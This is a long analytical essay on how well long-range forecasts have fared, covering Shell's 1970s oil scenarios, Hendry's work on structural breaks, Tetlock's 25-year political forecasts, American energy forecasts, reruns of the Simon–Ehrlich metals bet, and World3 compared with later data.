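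Wack moved to Shell's London office in 1971 and worked with Ted Newland, who had been studying the long-term future of oil since 1965. In one of their first four scenarios, the governments of oil-producing countries tripled their tax on each barrel in 1975, when a price agreement signed in Tehran was due for renegotiation. The scenarios covered a wide range of futures, but managers did not know how to use them. The team then looked at what each producing country would want.

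Oil companies expected to meet rising demand by having Saudi Arabia pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985. Wack and his colleagues doubted that its government would agree, because it could not usefully spend so much oil revenue, and inflation would erode whatever it put in the bank. Iran could spend the money, but they expected its reserves to start shrinking after about five years, giving it a reason to seek higher prices instead of higher output. They found no country with both ample reserves and ample uses for the revenue. On this reasoning, at least one producing country would restrict supply even if there was plenty of oil in the ground.

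In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios. In the first, supply fell short around 1975 and prices rose substantially. In the second, the world had enough oil, and the team used these scenarios to show managers how much they were taking for granted. One of these required what the team called three miracles: huge discoveries in every region, producers willing to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no wars or accidents, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region about a 30% chance of providing the necessary reserves. If those chances were independent, the probability that three regions would all succeed was 0.3³, or less than 3%.

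Wack wrote that by 1973 the team was certain of the disruption but did not know when it would come, how far prices would rise or how governments and companies would react. That October, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and Arab producers cut output and stopped selling oil to some of Israel's supporters.

| | Shell's scenarios of 1972 and early 1973 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Producers limit supply and prices rise sharply | The same |
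| Date | Around 1975 | October 1973 |
| Trigger | Renegotiation of the Tehran agreement | War and an embargo |
| Price per barrel | $6.15 in the highest scenario | About $11 by early 1974 |

The highest price comes from the January 1973 scenario book, which Jefferson consulted. His own guess before joining Shell had been $10 to $12. He adds that the damage to growth and inflation was worse than Shell's operating companies had expected. But producing countries with more revenue than they could spend put it back into the world economy without the serious trouble that many people at Shell had feared.

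Shell's response before the shock was limited. Its top managers extended scenario planning to more of the company and warned the governments of oil-importing countries. But Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the scenarios. Most of the remaining managers changed their minds only when the embargo began. Shell then gave its national companies more freedom to respond to local conditions, which Wack thought helped them adjust faster. Economics Online's *The 1973 Oil Crisis and Shell's Scenario Planning* credits the scenarios with persuading Shell to convert more heavy oil into lighter fuels. This fits Wack's analysis, since power stations could replace heavy oil with coal or nuclear energy, while cars had no ready substitute for petrol.

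The same reasoning led to an expensive mistake. Shell expected higher oil prices to make nuclear power attractive, so in 1973 it bought half of Gulf General Atomic, a reactor business. It sold its share back in 1981 after deciding that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices. Jefferson also says that Wack and Newland paid too little attention to the risks that led to the second oil shock, which followed the Iranian revolution of 1979. Jefferson had suspected since 1976 that the Shah would fall, but only one colleague on the team supported him.

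Most of the evidence for Shell's success comes from people who took part. Wack published his account twelve years after the embargo. Fosbrook found that Kleiner, who made Wack famous as a corporate visionary, also ghostwrote books by two other former Shell planners, and that later historians often relied on these accounts without checking them. Jefferson also took part, and his version favours his own judgement over Wack's. The claim that the team described a supply crisis in advance is better supported, because historians have found the presentations in the archives. Turnbull argues from Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence the company.

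There is much less evidence that Shell anticipated events better than its competitors. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) reports that a BP study also foresaw that OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, might restrict supply. Other oil companies warned governments of shortages. Even Wilkinson and Kupers, who admire Shell's method and interviewed almost every surviving veteran of it, found "no solid examples" of Shell doing better than other companies in this respect. Even so, *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) still credits one of Shell's scenarios with anticipating the tripling of oil prices.

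### Can a scenario be wrong?

Scenario planners usually reply that they were not trying to predict anything. Jeremy Bentham, Shell's head of scenarios, wrote in the company's history of the practice that "Scenarios give us lenses that help us see future prospects more clearly" (Shell, 2013). Newland described his job as manipulating people into being open-minded. The futurist Andy Hines admits that when clients ask about his track record, he first tries to change the subject. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines (2009) explains that futurists think the future is too complex to get right, so they prefer to describe a range of possibilities and then watch which one develops.

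This is a reasonable aim, but it can make scenarios impossible to test. If oil prices quadruple, the planners can point to the scenario in which they rose, and if prices stay flat, they can say they never made a forecast. Planners who take credit for the first result should accept blame for some others. Kahn wrote that nobody should use a scenario to predict, but he also compared his work to describing the important horses in a race, chosen partly for their chance of winning. That comparison implies that outcomes missing from the scenarios should not happen very often.

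One test is therefore whether the outcome fell within the set of scenarios. Muehlhauser suggests that if the real world of 2000 had roughly matched one of Kahn and Wiener's main projections, that would be modest evidence for their method, and a world unlike any of them would count against it. The test should score the main elements of each scenario separately, because a detailed scenario is almost sure to be wrong somewhere. If five independent events each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is only 33%. The test should also penalize wide sets, as tests of prediction intervals penalize wide intervals. By this standard, Shell's scenarios included the direction in which the price moved and the main reason for it, but not the level it reached.

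Another test of a scenario is whether its signposts appeared, and in the right order. Dates make this easier to check. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, gives dates for a sequence of events. Forecasters should agree on the signposts in advance and have an outsider judge them, because they may be lenient with their own forecasts. In 2009, for example, Hines rated 107 forecasts for the year 2025 that he had helped to write in the 1990s. He rated the forecast that energy use per person in advanced countries would fall to 66% of its 1990 level as "on track", although he also wrote that this would not happen if present trends continued.

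The hardest test of scenarios is whether they improve decisions. Wilkinson and Kupers believe that Shell's scenarios for particular projects or countries did so, but that its global scenarios helped only indirectly. They also cite a survey of 77 large companies that found benefits from formal foresight work, including a better ability to notice change. However, *strategy+business* reports that most companies that write scenarios struggle to base real decisions on them. *Four decades of business scenarios* found that scenarios influenced companies when the team that wrote them stayed together to carry out the plans. Shell could have compared the third of its decision centres that acted on the 1972 scenarios with the rest, but Wack's account doesn't include this comparison.

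Planners can at least check a decision against the scenarios before making it. Shell's team did this in 1973 by asking how much the company would regret preparing for a disruption that arrived 5 or 15 years late. Suppose expanding a refinery would earn $100 million if demand keeps growing but lose $150 million if there is an oil shock, while upgrading it would earn $60 million without a shock and $20 million with one. Upgrading then earns $40 million less than expanding if there is no shock and comes out $170 million ahead if there is one. Expanding is better on average only if the chance of a shock is below 40/(40 + 170), or about 19%. So even if the scenarios come without probabilities, a manager who upgrades to maximize average profit is betting that the chance of a shock is above 19%.

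## The case that neither method survives a regime shift

Trend forecasters assume that a rate of change will continue, and scenario writers assume that they understand what drives it. Sceptics think both methods can fail in a regime shift, because it changes the relationships that statisticians measure and that experts learn from experience. They base this on a mathematical argument about forecasting models and on several attempts to compare old forecasts with what happened.

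### When the average moves

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry developed the mathematical argument in the 1990s, and Hendry's *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models* (2004) extends it. Most economic models assume that a quantity returns to some normal level after a disturbance, such as 5% for unemployment. Such a model can forecast well while the normal level stays the same. If that level moves, which Clements and Hendry call a location shift, the model's forecasts keep reverting towards the old level.

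Suppose an index of a country's oil imports normally stands at 100 and, after any disturbance, moves halfway back to that level each year. A forecaster has learned both facts from decades of data. At the end of year zero, a new law lowers the normal level to 60. Imports fall to 80, then 70, then 65 over the next three years, but the forecaster still expects them to move halfway back to 100 each year. A colleague uses the latest value as the forecast for the following year.

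| Year | Actual imports | Forecast: halfway back to 100 | Error | Forecast: latest value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| 3 | 65 | 85 | 20 | 70 | 5 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 20 | 65 | 2.5 |

The first forecaster's prediction is 20 too high every year for as long as the model keeps the old normal level. New data don't help, because the forecaster reads each fall in imports as a wider gap that is about to close. From year two onwards, the forecaster predicts a rise every year while imports keep falling. The model makes these errors even though it was exactly right about how imports behaved until the law changed. According to Hendry, basing the model on a sound theory of causes does not help either.

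The colleague's error halves each year because the latest value already includes some of the law's effect. But the colleague had no warning of the shift and also missed by 20 in year one. If both had made a ten-year forecast in year zero, both would have predicted 100 and missed by about 40.

Hendry's example is British money holdings, which close only about a tenth of the gap to their long-run level in each period. After a large shift, a model that predicts a return to the old level misses by 5% in the next period, more than three times its usual error, and its long-range forecasts eventually miss by 50%. A rule that repeats the latest change also fails when the shift happens, but one period later its average error is only about 0.5%.

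The same thing can happen with a trend. *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, by Hendry and Jennifer Castle for the Economics Observatory, describes how the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, forecast British output per hour. Growth slowed after the financial crisis of 2007–09, but the office kept predicting a return to the old rate, so its successive five-year forecasts were too high. A method that updated the trend quickly would have cut the typical error from 3.6 index points to 1.2, although it too would have reacted only after the slowdown began.

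Farmer and Lafond's random walk recovers from a jump in the level of costs because it starts from the latest cost. But it adjusts slowly when the rate of change shifts, because it projects the average rate of past years. If that average covers 20 years, the estimated rate has moved only a quarter of the way to the new one five years after the shift.

Experts can make the same mistake without a model. The British economist John Kay complains that oil forecasters always expect the price to return to its long-term average within a year or two and then rise steadily. Forecasts for the same period, all made more than a decade ahead, ranged from below $30 a barrel to above $100. The main difference between them was whether oil was cheap or expensive when each was made.

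### Forecasting world politics 25 years ahead

Hendry's argument shows what happens to a forecast after a shift, but not how often forecasters face one. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, tested people's judgement over 5, 10 and 25 years by scoring forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. They chose questions about things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

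Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some of them specialists in the subject and the rest well-educated generalists. They estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and conduct a test to prove it. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points.

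Tetlock and colleagues compared their Brier scores (lower is better) with two baselines. The no-change rule gave every event a probability of zero. The base-rate rule gave every event a probability equal to how often such events turned out to happen, which nobody could have known at the time.

| | No change | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
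| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nuclear specialists did well even over 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the others, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists had no advantage at any horizon on questions about borders. Errors on those questions also grew about two and a half times as fast, and by year 25 both groups were only slightly more accurate than the base rate.

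The nuclear result depends on very few events. Five of the 42 nuclear questions ended in a declaration within 25 years, but those five involved only India, Pakistan and North Korea, because the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years. Sceptics can also object that the questions were easy and the period was calm. Tetlock and colleagues accept that they chose favourable questions, but reply that the specialists still did better when the comparison covered only hard cases, such as these three countries and Iran.

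A war could have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the generalists gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists' average score on the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73 (lower is better). Good scores from a quiet period are therefore weak evidence of who would forecast best in a violent one.

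Many forecasters also underestimated how quickly risk adds up over time. An event with a 20% chance in each five-year period has a 67% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct arithmetic.

### American energy forecasts and the oil shocks

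Energy forecasters in the 1970s faced the kind of break that Tetlock's nuclear specialists were spared. In Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, three energy researchers compared old forecasts of American energy use in 2000 with the actual figure, 103 exajoules. (An exajoule is a billion billion joules.)

For decades before 1973, American energy use grew in step with the economy. The last official forecast before that year's oil embargo assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year. Actual growth from the early 1970s averaged little more than 1% a year. After the price shocks of 1973 and 1979, the country began to use energy much more efficiently, and energy use stopped growing in step with the economy.

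| Forecast for 2000 | Method | Exajoules | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | Trends and professional judgement | 141 | 37% |
| US government, before the 1973 embargo | Trend extrapolation | 201 | 95% |
| Revised government forecast, 1975 | Trend adjusted for higher prices and new policies | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | Econometric model | 168 | 63% |

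The 1975 revision came after the embargo and still missed by two-thirds, so knowing about the shock was not enough. The economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson also assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that turned out to be about right. Later analysts found that models of this type gave the correct energy use only with prices several times higher than the real ones, so a forecaster who knew the future price could still be wrong about how people would respond to it. The analysts blamed the models' inability to represent how technology improves in response to events.

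The 1963 forecast of energy use by Resources for the Future, an American research organisation, was almost exactly right for 1980, but only because two errors cancelled out. Energy use grew faster than forecast in the 1960s and much more slowly than forecast after the embargo. After 1980, the forecast exceeded actual use by a growing margin.

Consulting many forecasters would have helped little. When Craig and colleagues added the actual figure to a graph of forecasts from the 1970s, it fell at the very bottom of the range. They argue that a model deserves high confidence only if the system it describes keeps the same structure over time and when conditions outside the model change. Unlike a satellite's orbit, a country's energy use does not meet this standard. If they are right, nobody can know in advance how wrong a long-range energy forecast might be, which contradicts the trend forecasters'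 claim to know their likely errors.

The exception was Amory Lovins, an energy analyst who drew up a scenario in 1976 to show that the country could prosper on much less energy. His total for energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right, but he expected use to be falling by then, and it was rising. Smil (2006), in *Energy at the Crossroads*, adds that Lovins expected about 32 exajoules from small-scale renewable sources, ten times the actual contribution.

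Vaclav Smil, an energy scholar at the University of Manitoba, thinks such errors are systematic. Supporters of nuclear power were as wrong as supporters of renewables. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast 1,200 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2000, but the country had only 81.5 by then. In his view, technology improves gradually for long periods, with great leaps in between that nobody can time. Countries have also invested so much in the old energy system that a new source spreads more slowly than enthusiasts expect. By his account, it needs decades to win even 15 to 20% of its market.

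In an earlier book with the same title, Smil wrote that "we should abandon all detailed quantitative point forecasts", according to Issues in Science and Technology. Yet in 2006 he made a long-range forecast that the costs of new energy technologies would not fall exponentially, citing as evidence that the price of silicon for solar panels had more than doubled. Solar panels then became far cheaper. Smil had mistaken a temporary shortage for a sign that the trend would not hold, an error that sceptics are especially likely to make.

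### Bad forecasts, or too little evidence?

In a 2019 study for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser tried to measure the accuracy of past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, and concluded that he could learn very little from them. Many were too vague to score, like the 1964 one about reliable weather forecasts. Others were precise but hard to check. One was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources had no figures for exactly that year, and it was unclear what counted as a city.

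Most of the forecasters had not given probabilities either. Words like "likely" are a poor substitute because readers may misunderstand them. In 1961, President Kennedy's military chiefs told him that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase meant odds of three to one against, but Kennedy may have thought the odds were better. Muehlhauser also found few baselines to compare the forecasts with, and little sign that anyone had planned to check them, so the forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy.

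These problems make it hard to say how good the old forecasts were, which weakens the sceptics' case as well as their opponents'. For example, Muehlhauser found a smaller decline than he had expected when he looked up the scores from Tetlock's earlier research, which people often cite to show that expert accuracy declines towards chance within five years. The experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average for forecasts of one or two years, and by about 16 points for longer forecasts, mostly of three to five years.

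The energy forecasts were bad, and poor record-keeping can't explain their errors, because they gave a number and a date that can be checked against official statistics. Working back from the official forecast of 201 exajoules in 2000 at 3.6% a year puts energy use in the early 1970s at roughly 75 exajoules. A forecast of no change from that level would have missed the 2000 figure by about 28 exajoules, while the official forecast missed it by 98.

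### Replies from the other camps

Supporters of trend forecasts and supporters of scenarios can both reply that a decision rarely depends on a single correct number. Suppose a town expects to have between 200,000 and 600,000 people in 20 years. It can build a waterworks for 200,000 and buy enough land to expand. If it had only a forecast of 400,000, it might build a plant that is too big for 200,000 people and has no room to expand for 600,000.

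However, the range has to be wide enough, and past data may not show how wide that is. Economics Observatory describes a simple model that usually does well in forecasting competitions. The model's 95% intervals for British output in 2020, calculated from data up to December 2019, look tiny compared with the fall during the pandemic. Farmer and Lafond's wider intervals allow for breaks, but only of the size found in their data. The failed British forecast was still useful, because the gap between it and the actual figures gives an estimate of how much output was lost to the pandemic.

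Their other reply is that many series do not break within the period that matters. If the yearly chance of a turning point is 5%, a forecast has a 77% chance of lasting five years, compared with the 18% chance that Kahn's projection had of lasting 33. The same trend can therefore be a reasonable guide for a company signing a five-year contract and a poor one for someone building a dam. In Tetlock's study, 88% of the nuclear questions and 77% of the border questions had seen no change after 25 years, although he had picked them partly for their stability.

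Scenario writers can add that people who look at causes can see some breaks in advance. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission correctly expected growth in electricity demand to slow, partly because nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, so few were left to buy it. Craig and colleagues point out that the forecast could still have been wrong if people had built larger houses or kept them colder.

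Tetlock and colleagues describe a more general answer to the sceptics, which is that anyone who gives no weight to past trends or to forecasters with good records must be certain that a break has already made them worthless, and that is also a strong claim about the future. The sceptics mainly worry that forecasts will give false reassurance. In the 1960s American utilities helped pay for early nuclear plants because they expected demand for electricity to keep growing and nuclear costs to fall. Growth in demand slowed sharply after the oil shocks, costs did not fall as predicted, and by the 1980s new orders had stopped.

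## Resource prices: who would have won, and in which decades

The best-known test of a long-run price forecast is the bet Simon won against Ehrlich. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials and the date. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper bought $200 worth of each at September 1980 prices. Reason's *Betting on Humanity's Future* describes the agreement as a futures contract that required Simon to sell Ehrlich the same quantities ten years later at 1980 prices, adjusted for inflation. If the metals cost more by then, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000 in 1980 money, but Simon's potential loss was unlimited.

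In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, in 1990 dollars. The basket had cost $1,000 in 1980, which had the buying power of $1,587 in 1990, according to the inflation figures in USGS's *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* (2013). Ehrlich's payment was 36% of that, which matches the 36% real fall that other accounts report. In Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), Hannah Ritchie treats the payment as a 58% fall because she compares it with the original $1,000 without adjusting for inflation.

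The basket therefore cost about $1,011 ($1,587 − $576) in 1990, nearly the same number of dollars as in 1980. Annual average prices show roughly how the metals contributed. The combined figure for nickel and chromium is what remains after subtracting the other three metals.

| Metal | Cost in 1980 | Cost in 1990 | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | $200 | $240 | −24% |
| Tin | $200 | $91 | −71% |
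| Tungsten | $200 | $94 | −70% |
| Nickel and chromium | $400 | $586 | −8% |
| Whole basket | $1,000 | $1,011 | −36% |

These figures contradict the common claim that the prices of all five metals fell even before adjusting for inflation. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) repeats this claim, as does *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009), which cites John Tierney's 1990 report in the *New York Times Magazine*. But Tierney wrote only that all five prices fell after adjusting for inflation.

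Tin and tungsten account for most of Simon's winnings, and politics had a lot to do with the fall in both prices. Producing and consuming countries had supported the price of tin through the International Tin Council, which bought the metal whenever it became too cheap. The council ran out of credit in late 1985, and the average price fell from $5.96 a pound that year to $3.83 the next. Tungsten became cheaper partly because China exported more of it. Simon had originally offered to bet on materials that governments did not control, a condition tin hardly met. He would still have won without these two metals, because the prices of the other three fell by an average of 13% in real terms.

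Ehrlich thought the result meant nothing. Meadows reports that Ehrlich compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far.

### Running the bet again

Kiel and colleagues asked how often each man would have won the same bet in other years. They used American prices for the five metals from 1900 to 2007, adjusted for consumer inflation, and assumed that someone bought equal dollar amounts of each metal in every possible starting year. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 ten-year bets, with an average real gain of 10.5%. The decade Simon bet on was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich. Over 25 years, Ehrlich would have won 59% of 83 bets.

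The 98 results are much weaker evidence than 98 independent bets would be. A bet from 1970 to 1980 and one from 1971 to 1981 share nine of their ten years, so a single boom can decide many bets in a row. The data contain only ten non-overlapping decades. If the two men were equally likely to win each bet, Ehrlich would have less than a 2% chance of winning at least 60 of 98 independent bets, but a 38% chance of winning at least six of ten. The 25-year results are weaker still, since the period contains only four non-overlapping bets of that length.

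Ritchie used the same kind of data but scored each metal separately, from the start to the end of each calendar decade. The two men would each have won about half the time. Her count can differ from a count of whole baskets partly because one large price rise can outweigh several small falls. If four of the metals become 20% cheaper and the fifth doubles in price, Simon wins four of the five separate bets but loses the combined bet, because the basket rises from $1,000 to $1,040.

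Ritchie also shows how much the end date mattered in the original bet. If it had ended in 1989, nickel and chromium would both have been more expensive than in 1980.

Pooley and Tupy (2020) report the result most favourable to Simon in *Luck or insight?*. They replaced real prices with time prices, the hours of work needed to buy the metals, and extended the data to 2019. In the full article, reprinted by Human Progress, they found that Simon would then have won 54.2% of 110 ten-year bets. The original agreement was void if the United States was at war on the settlement date, so they also removed 37 war years. Simon would have won 69.9% of the remaining 73 bets.

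Using time prices instead of real prices can change who wins a bet. Tin rose 48% between 1961 and 1971, from $1.133 to $1.673 a pound. Consumer prices rose 35%, so the real price of tin rose by 1.48/1.35, or about 9%, and Ehrlich would have won. Blue-collar pay has grown by an average of 4.7% a year since 1900, according to Pooley and Tupy. At that rate, pay would have risen 58% over the decade, the time price of tin would have fallen about 7%, and Simon would have won. He would also have won if pay had grown by only 4% a year.

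The better measure depends on what the bet is meant to test. The time price, which Simon had long used, is the right measure of whether workers can afford more metal. But when pay grows faster than consumer prices, the time price of almost anything will fall, even if its real price stays the same. The time price is therefore a poor test of whether metals are becoming scarce relative to other goods. Using it also changes the bet, since the two men had agreed to adjust for consumer inflation.

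Inflation figures can also err in the other direction. If statisticians do not fully allow for quality improvements in other goods, they overstate inflation and make metals look cheaper than they are. Overstating inflation by one percentage point a year would hide a real rise of about 10% over a decade, enough to change the winner of a close bet.

Removing the war years follows the original agreement, but it also removes many of Simon's losses. Pooley and Tupy's percentages imply that he would have won about 60 of the 110 bets, including 51 of the 73 they kept but only about nine of the 37 they dropped. Someone making a ten-year forecast does not know whether the period will end in a war, and a mining company cannot cancel its investments if one breaks out. Pooley and Tupy also count the War on Terror as a war, although it began shortly before Chinese demand pushed up metal prices for unrelated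 reasons.

*Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats the bet as an investment, with Simon as a short seller, who profits when an asset loses value, and Ehrlich as the asset's owner. According to *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), Emmett and Grabowski think Simon should have insisted on a basket with as many resources as possible, because a wide basket follows the general trend more closely. If the random changes in each price were independent, a basket of 40 resources would have about a third as much random variation as a basket of five. The reduction would be smaller in practice because metal prices often rise and fall together.

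Emmett and Grabowski then simulated many repetitions of the bet, and Simon won 37% of them. This is close to Kiel and colleagues' result, but it does not independently confirm that result if the simulated prices are modeled on the same century of real prices.

| Rerun | Price adjusted for | Bets compared | Simon's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Consumer prices | 98 overlapping decades | 39% |
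| Our World in Data | Consumer prices | Each metal in each calendar decade | About half |
| Pooley and Tupy | Hourly pay | 110 overlapping decades | 54% |
| Pooley and Tupy, without war years | Hourly pay | 73 overlapping decades | 70% |
| Emmett and Grabowski | Consumer prices | Simulated decades | 37% |

### A century of prices

Ten years is a short time to test either man's theory. Ritchie found that the real prices of the five metals have risen and fallen since 1900 without changing much overall. Meanwhile, annual production of copper grew about 40-fold and that of nickel about 250-fold. This is strong evidence against Ehrlich's prediction that growing demand would soon make metals much more expensive, but weaker evidence for Simon's claim that prices end up lower after a shortage than before it. The most accurate century-long forecast would have been no change in real prices.

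Pooley and Tupy calculate that the time price of the basket still fell by 87% between 1900 and 2019, because its dollar price rose about 30-fold while blue-collar pay rose about 236-fold. Real metal prices changed little, so almost all of this gain to workers came from higher real pay.

A wider set of commodities gives a slightly less favourable picture. An updated version of *From Boom to Bust* (Jacks, 2013) covers the real prices of 40 commodities from 1900 to 2015. Jacks weighted each commodity by the value of its production in 1975 and found that real prices rose by 34% from 1950 to 2015, or 0.45% a year. Oil, natural gas and precious metals had become more expensive since 1900, while grains and crops such as cotton had become cheaper. Results for other metals were mixed, with chromium rising, for example, and zinc and lead falling.

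Economists disagree partly because they choose different commodities and weight them differently. An earlier study found that real prices fell by about 1% a year from the mid-19th century. It left out energy and weighted commodities by their share of imports, which favored the crops that were getting cheaper. Jacks also warns that weighting by the value of production in 2011 would give too much influence to commodities whose prices had recently soared.

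Jacks separated each price into a long-run trend, a medium-run cycle and short-run fluctuations. He used a statistical filter to classify movements lasting more than 70 years as trend and those lasting 20 to 70 years as cycles. A cycle begins when industrialisation and the growth of cities increase demand faster than producers can build mines and wells. Prices stay above trend for years, which encourages exploration and new technology, and then fall below it when the new supply arrives. This is close to Simon's account of how people respond to shortages, but the response can take decades.

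Jacks identified one complete cycle from 1965 to 1996, so the 1980 bet covered part of its decline. A trend of 0.45% a year adds about 5% over a decade, much less than a cycle can move prices. The winner of a ten-year bet may therefore have been right about the cycle, perhaps by luck, but wrong about the trend. Forecasters cannot simply use the cycles to choose a better starting date, because Jacks warns that they are not regular, let alone predictable.

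The next upswing began in the late 1990s, and forecasters who had extended the previous fall were far too low. In 2010 dollars, tin cost $22.41 a pound in 1980 and $4.69 in 2000, a fall of 7.5% a year. A forecaster who continued that trend would have predicted $2.15 for 2010, when the actual price was $12.40. A forecast of no change from 2000 would also have been much too low, but closer. Following Simon's advice to use a long history would have reduced the error, because continuing the much gentler decline since 1959 gives $4.16.

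Kirchner attributes the rise in commodity prices mainly to China's industrialisation. For tin, USGS lists further reasons, including floods and mine disasters in China, the closure of illegal mines in Indonesia, and the replacement of toxic lead with tin. A specialist could have noticed both the production problems and Chinese demand before they appeared in a 20-year trend, but could not have worked out from them how much prices would rise.

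Real commodity prices mostly fell again during the 2010s, so anyone who extended the boom from 2010 forecast prices that were too high. China's growth may have caused a long cycle rather than a permanent change in the trend, but the distinction matters little to someone making a ten-year forecast in 2000. In Kirchner's update, Simon clearly wins a 99-year bet starting in 1900, but by 2024 only copper and nickel were still cheaper in real terms than in 1900.

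### Other bets on resources and welfare

In 1995, Ehrlich and Schneider offered to bet Simon $1,000 on each of 15 trends over the following decade, including higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, less cropland per person and more deaths from AIDS. Simon refused, objecting that the measures had no direct connection to human welfare. He compared the offer to betting on the weather at the Olympics instead of the athletes' performances. Desrochers and colleagues found that he would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends.

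Most of Simon's own indicators improved, and only skin cancer rates became worse. According to *Truth Serum*, a post on the blog *Bet On It*, world life expectancy was 66.1 years in 1994, increased by 2.6 years over the next decade, and had reached 72.6 by 2018. Both sides could therefore win by choosing trends that were already moving their way. For example, carbon dioxide and life expectancy can both keep rising for a decade. This supports extrapolation as a forecasting method, but it does not settle whether the world was getting better overall.

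Simon did lose a bet on a resource price. In 1996 he bet $1,000 with David South, a forestry professor at Auburn University, that the real price of timber would fall over the next five years. He paid early, in 1997, because he expected the price to stay above its 1996 level, which it did.

A later bet tested Simon's approach on fuel. In 2008 the economist Tyler Cowen criticised Simon's followers for inferring future prices from past ones. Bryan Caplan bet him that the real price of American gasoline would not rise over the next ten years. To win, Caplan needed the price in January 2018 to be below an inflation-adjusted threshold of $3.417 a gallon. The average for regular gasoline was $2.555, according to Econlib (2018), so he won by about 25%. But the bet had started in a year of very expensive oil, just as Simon's bet had started after a decade of mostly rising metal prices.

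### World3 against the data

In *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008), the Australian physicist Graham Turner compared scenarios from World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, with data from 1970 to 2000. The standard run, which ends in collapse, matched the data better than the scenarios that assumed widespread new technology or policies to stabilise the world.

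Gaya Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) used newer data and a later version of the model. The data now most closely matched two scenarios. One has twice the original resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while the other has rapid technological progress and a milder decline. These scenarios stay close together until about 2020, so the data could not show which future was more likely.

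A model can match decades of growth and still be wrong about what happens next. For example, output might grow 3% a year indefinitely in one model, and in another grow 3% a year until 2030 and then fall 3% a year. If output is 100 in 1970, both models give 438 in 2020, but in 2050 the first gives 1,064 and the second 320. A perfect match up to 2020 is therefore no reason to favor either model over the other.

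In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to fit recent data in *Recalibration of Limits to Growth*. The adjusted model still produced overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later. The researchers chose the parameters to fit the data, so the better fit does not count as a successful forecast. The predicted downturn would be a much better test. In the original standard run, industrial output per person begins to fall in about 2015, but in reality it kept growing.

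Metal prices are a limited test of World3, because the model keeps extraction costs low until about half of the original resources are gone and then raises them steeply. A century of flat prices is evidence against Ehrlich's view that scarcity was already close, but it cannot rule out a steep rise later. Prices could serve as an early indicator only if the modellers specified how far they should rise and by when.

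### Forecasting the price of oil

Forecasters have been wrong about oil both when they expected it to become cheaper and when they expected it to become scarce. Shell's 1971 study allowed for at most $3.50 a barrel in 1985, when oil cost about $27. In October 2000, with oil at about $30, the economist Zagros Madjd-Sadjadi bet David South that the real price would fall to $25 by 2010. It was $81 when Madjd-Sadjadi paid. Matthew Simmons made the opposite mistake in 2005, when he bet on $200 oil. Sabin calculates that the real price rose by less than 10% over the five years of that bet. In all three cases, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate or only slightly less accurate.

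Oil futures prices may not offer a better forecast, even though traders have money at stake on every contract, because the possibility of storing oil ties those prices to the current one. Suppose oil costs $60 today, and storing a barrel for a year costs $5, including interest. If buyers would pay $75 for delivery in a year, a trader could buy oil now, store it, and make a certain profit of $10. Traders who did this would push today's price up and the futures price down until the profit disappeared. A futures price can also include a payment for taking on risk, in which case it differs from the price traders expect.

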